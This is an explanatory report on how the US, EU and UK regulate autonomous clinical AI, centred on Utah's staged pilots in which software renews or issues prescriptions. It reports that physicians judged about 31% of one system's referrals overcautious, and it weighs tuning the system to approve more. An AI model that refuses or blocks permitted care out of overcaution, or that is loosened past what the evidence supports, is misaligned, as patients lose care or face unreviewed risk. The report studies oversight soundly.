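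The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants the MHRA to be able to authorise updates in advance. Its *Summary minutes* (2026) record that commissioners also wanted change control plans to include monitoring after sale. That could help with drift, which a plan limited to software changes would miss.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA also invited applications to AI Airlock, its testing programme for AI devices, whose new phase will focus on monitoring products after they go on sale. But accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law, so a company applying now would still have to follow the existing rules.

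### Which rules would notice creep

Two years after the program begins acting alone, 12% of its patients might have had no kidney test in the past year. At another clinic, which still uses the advisory version, doctors might have stopped reading its advice before they sign. The rules differ in how likely they are to reveal either problem:

| Rule | Patients outside the approved group | Doctors who stop checking |
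|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption | No | No |
| US device incident reports | Only if someone connects an injury to the software | Only if someone connects an injury to the software |
| US change control plan | Only if it includes checks on the patient mix | No |
| EU device law | Quite likely, if hospitals share data | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Quite likely | Possibly, from the logs |
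| UK staged authorisation, as proposed | Quite likely during the supervised stage | Possibly during the supervised stage |

EU device law handles unfamiliar patients best because it requires manufacturers to include checks for systematic use outside the intended purpose in their follow-up plans. The FDA controls what a company claims about a device, but US doctors can generally use it on patients it wasn't approved for. Even a careful hospital may not know how its patients differ from those in the training data. The Regulatory Review cites Price's observation that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their datasets.

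The rules are weaker on doctors who stop checking, because none sets a minimum review time or requires hospitals to report how often doctors overrule the software. The software's logs could easily show whether a doctor spends five seconds on each renewal instead of five minutes. Five seconds would be good evidence of a careless review, although a longer time wouldn't prove that the review was careful. A regulator could therefore require companies to report the typical review time alongside the results of random audits.

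### Licensing software like a doctor

Some people want to regulate autonomous systems more like doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks the software should meet rigorous standards, as doctors do through years of training and tests. Bressman compares today's situation to American medicine in the early 20th century, before the profession agreed on national benchmarks for training and licensing. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch.

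The FDA is considering a similar approach, "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes it. Utah officials have asked their state's medical board to help evaluate four models, which State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* calls "long-term regulatory hypotheses":

- **Collaborative practice.** The AI works with a physician who oversees it, much as some nurse practitioners do. Someone is clearly responsible, but the oversight could become nominal.
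- **Physician licensure.** The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division enforces the rules afterwards. This model explicitly divides the work between federal and state authorities.
- **Clinical trial framework.** Permission depends on evidence from structured, monitored trials. This would best show whether the system can safely act alone, but only for the version and patients in the trial.
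- **AI lifecycle management.** Someone monitors harm, drift and bias for as long as the system is in use. This is the best protection against gradual change, but it doesn't establish whether the system was good enough to begin with.

The models would work better together. The renewal program could pass a trial before acting alone, for example, and then face lifecycle monitoring.

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Perrone reports that many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, says resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears.

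Those fears may be real, but there are other reasons to doubt that a doctor's licence is a good template for regulating clinical AI. Medical exams are useful tests of people partly because those who pass have usually also spent years with patients. A language model can pass the exam and still fail when somebody rewords the questions. A doctor's licence also covers most of medicine, which would be far too broad for software that has been shown only to be able to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs.

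Updates are a bigger problem because the renewal program could change much more suddenly than a doctor would. If the company replaced its language model, every clinic using the program would get the new version. A licence would therefore have to apply to a particular version, with something like a change control plan for updates. Suspending the licence would also be much more disruptive than suspending one doctor's, because every clinic would lose the service at once.

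It is also unclear who should grant the licence. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and worry about confusion between regulators. Lenz's objection is more practical: the FDA's proposed tests are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names.

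Price would keep device regulation but have the FDA require evidence of how a system performs with minimal clinician supervision. Experts would then audit random samples of its work. For the renewal program, the FDA would need evidence of its mistakes before doctors correct them. If doctors fixed half the mistakes during a trial, the program would look twice as safe as it would be alone.

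## Utah's AI prescription pilots

In Utah's first prescription pilot, doctors have so far reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the results reflect the combined work of the software and the doctors. The software belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Utah signed a contract with Doctronic in October 2025, and the renewal service opened in January 2026. The state has since approved pilots with four other health companies, one of which will diagnose acne and write the initial prescription.

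### One renewal request

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes how she would request more. She creates a free account and verifies her identity through an outside company. Then she photographs her pill bottle, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it can't do this, it gives her an email address for technical support.

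Next, Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends her request to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks what she takes the drug for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had.

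The software then applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If a renewal seems appropriate, the software can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. If her answers conflict or suggest the drug is harming her, it must refer her to a physician, and she can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a Doctronic physician.

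Every prescription carries a physician's name, even in the later stages, when no physician will have read the request first, so the name is not evidence that a doctor checked it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for physicians as "untouched". But under the contract, the state's licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI made, though patients can still sue.

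### The three stages

The contract widens Doctronic's independence in steps:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In stage one, the software only gives advice. It becomes autonomous in stage two, when a patient may have taken the drug before a physician looks at the case.

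The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the first threshold. According to its FAQ, physicians must now review 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, and the Office must approve the move. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the company was already describing the threshold as 250 per drug class, although the signed contract set a single total of 250 patients. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

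This is an improvement, because under the old rule a good record on blood pressure tablets could have opened the way for antidepressants. But the Office now counts prescriptions instead of patients, which weakens the test a little. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come straight back to renew a second or third drug. If each patient renewed two drugs in the same group, 250 prescriptions would come from only 125 people. If one drug makes up 2% of its group, physicians will have seen about five renewals of it.

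The contract also doesn't define a passing result. It sets no minimum for any of the measures it lists, such as the approval rate and how often physicians agree with the AI, which leaves a lot to the Office's judgement.

Accounts of stage two also conflict. The contract requires physicians to review every renewal for those 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If each patient had one renewal, the sample would cover 100 cases instead of 1,000. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors would rule out error rates above about 3%, rather than above about 0.3%.

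The pilot was still in stage one in August 2026, seven months after it opened. In July, Perrone had reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The 12-month contract ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the Office.

### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Per 100 requests, that gives:

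| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Refer | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Refer | Overcautious | 8.7 |

Acting alone, the AI would have sent those roughly 6.5 prescriptions (72 × 0.09) to a pharmacy. Some were probably fine, since the blood test a physician asks for may come back normal. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually disagreed with the request for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, which leaves about 2 of the 72 that neither approved.

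The method behind the 97% figure favoured the AI, though. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had objected, so the second review could improve the AI's result but not worsen it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 65.5 accepted renewals per 100 requests and objected to 5% of them, there would have been about 3 more disputed cases per 100 requests. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

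In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible, but it can't show that the patients were safe, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If 20 of 1,000 patients had developed kidney disease and didn't mention it, the AI could recommend all 20 renewals and a physician reading the same interviews could approve them. The AI and the physician would agree in all 20 cases, even though all 20 patients may be on the wrong drug or dose.

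Evaluators need information from outside the interview, such as later blood tests and hospital admissions, to find such mistakes. To measure the benefits, they need to compare users with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way or didn't manage to renew them. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of these measurements for later stages, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

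This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were approving every prescription at the time, and a patient whose kidney function slowly declines may never connect the decline with a renewal.

The benefits could still be large. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, including cost and running out of refills. An AI that renews prescriptions can help with refills, but it doesn't make the drugs cheaper.

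Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since so many referrals were overcautious. A looser threshold could also let through cases that physicians thought the AI was right to refer. If, in every 100 patients, the system approved all 8.7 overcautious referrals and one in ten of the other 19.3, about 2 more patients would get a renewal without the physician review they needed. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it. Tuning would also make the earlier reviews weaker evidence, because they tested a more cautious version. Michelle Mello's warning about scope creep covers this sort of change, and the safest response would be to restart the count of 250.

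### Patients whose condition has changed

The system is most likely to fail with patients whose health or treatment has changed since their last prescription. The May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists information that a full medical record may contain but Surescripts doesn't reliably show. The patient may have new kidney disease, be pregnant, or be taking an antidepressant despite a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky. A specialist may also have stopped the drug while the old prescription still looks active.

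Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril has become pregnant. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so she should stop taking it. The chatbot asks about recent changes in her health, and if she mentions the pregnancy it should refer her. But she may not know yet, or may not think it matters for a blood pressure tablet. Her pill bottle, pharmacy record and answers will then look the same as those of a woman who can safely continue, so no OOD detector can tell the two women apart, as with the COVID-19 records from before and after vaccination. The system would need other information, such as a pregnancy test or a recent note from her doctor.

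Other unfamiliar patients, such as those who take a rare combination of drugs, are easier to detect, and fixed rules can send many of them to a physician.

About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to a survey cited in the memo. They may gain the most from an easy way to renew a prescription, but they are less likely to have recent test results or a doctor who would notice that something has changed. Even when a patient has a doctor, that doctor may not know about the renewal, as Managed Healthcare Executive points out. The Office acknowledges it doesn't know how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients, so results from the first users may not apply to later ones.

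### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking Utah to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also wrote in June to express concern and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

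The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They described the board's role as advisory and said in a footnote that the board had sidestepped the intent of Utah's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

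Physicians were reviewing every renewal in April, which was a good reason not to suspend the pilot then. But that reason doesn't apply to the board's objection to stages two and three, when patients could receive drugs without that review.

In its May memo, the Office argues more convincingly that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment either. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the Office accepts that this is only a partial defence. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Up-to-date records also matter most in long-term illness.

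The memo describes three possible policies on medical records. Utah could prohibit an AI renewal unless Doctronic retrieves the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment. It could instead require Doctronic to recommend these steps but let patients decline, or leave the rules unchanged. The Office chose the second policy, under which Doctronic must make the recommendation on the patient's first or second visit and note the reason if the patient declines.

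The case against the strict policy is weaker than the memo suggests. The policy need not shut out people with no regular doctor, because they could take the free appointment instead. Doctronic's drug list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself says kidney results are relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which it recommends a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These examples weaken the memo's argument that records would add little because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

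For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memo proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a visit with a physician at about 90 days, and current test results on file. Any sign of bleeding would send the request to a physician. These rules would protect patients better than a general recommendation to share records, because the refill would depend on the checks. The Office has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

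The memo also found a liability problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. According to the Office's FAQ, participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

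The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but it now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office and reviews new proposals, which addresses its complaint about being left out. The dispute over whether software can reassess a patient is still unresolved.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's second prescription pilot, with the psychiatric clinic Legion Health, dates from about April 2026, when TechRepublic reported the agreement in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Legion's AI may renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for stable patients. It may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. Patients with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects are sent straight to a clinician.

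This pilot has the numerical tests that Doctronic's contract lacks. According to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards, they must agree on more than 99%, which allows at most nine. Both of Doctronic's figures, 91% and the more generous 97%, would fail the first test.

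The test is demanding, but a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck. A company could also raise its agreement rate by referring more patients and keeping only the easiest cases, so the Office needs to look at the referral rate too.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women, but neither had started by 8 October. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its software will diagnose acne in adults and choose a first treatment.

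A renewal system can rely on a doctor's earlier diagnosis, but Nolla's has to distinguish acne from conditions that can look like it, such as rosacea. The software uses photographs of the face and structured answers, and can prescribe only approved creams and gels. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The limits on treatment keep the likely harm from a wrong diagnosis low, though a patient with another skin disease could still lose time using the wrong cream.

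ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The Office's FAQ gives some different details, including the frequency of reviews and a requirement that two physicians approve each prescription at first. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement and never miss a case that its rules should have stopped. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

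Nolla's pilot also has a stopping rule. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause the autonomous service and return to physician review of every case. Doctronic's original contract lets the state end the pilot at any time but has no automatic pause.

Whether all this is autonomy creep depends partly on whether one looks at a single pilot or at the whole programme. Here is what Utah knew from its prescription pilots when it granted each permission:

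| Date | New permission | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | None |
| April 2026 | Legion: psychiatric renewals | About three months of Doctronic in stage one |
| October 2026 | Nolla: first acne prescriptions; August: renewals | Five months of published Doctronic data, all from stage one |

Each pilot on its own looks like staged autonomy. By August, Doctronic hadn't skipped a stage, and the state had lengthened Doctronic's first stage and shortened its drug list. The newer agreements have better tests. It would be unfair to call this uncontrolled expansion, especially since a physician had approved every Doctronic renewal that patients had received.

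The programme as a whole is harder to defend. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions before it had published any results from an AI prescribing alone, and results from Doctronic's renewals can't show whether Nolla can diagnose a rash. There is a reasonable case for running several small pilots at once, since testing them one after another could take years and acne creams are fairly low-risk. But every agreement already includes a path to the AI acting alone, so Utah is permitting more than the evidence supports, even if the software hasn't yet gone beyond that evidence. Whether these products also need the FDA's permission is still unsettled.

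The state's slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once Doctronic has proved safe. The Office says a company that misses a benchmark will not advance. To apply that rule to Doctronic, the Office would have to set a benchmark and publish it before the first group of drugs reaches 250 prescriptions.
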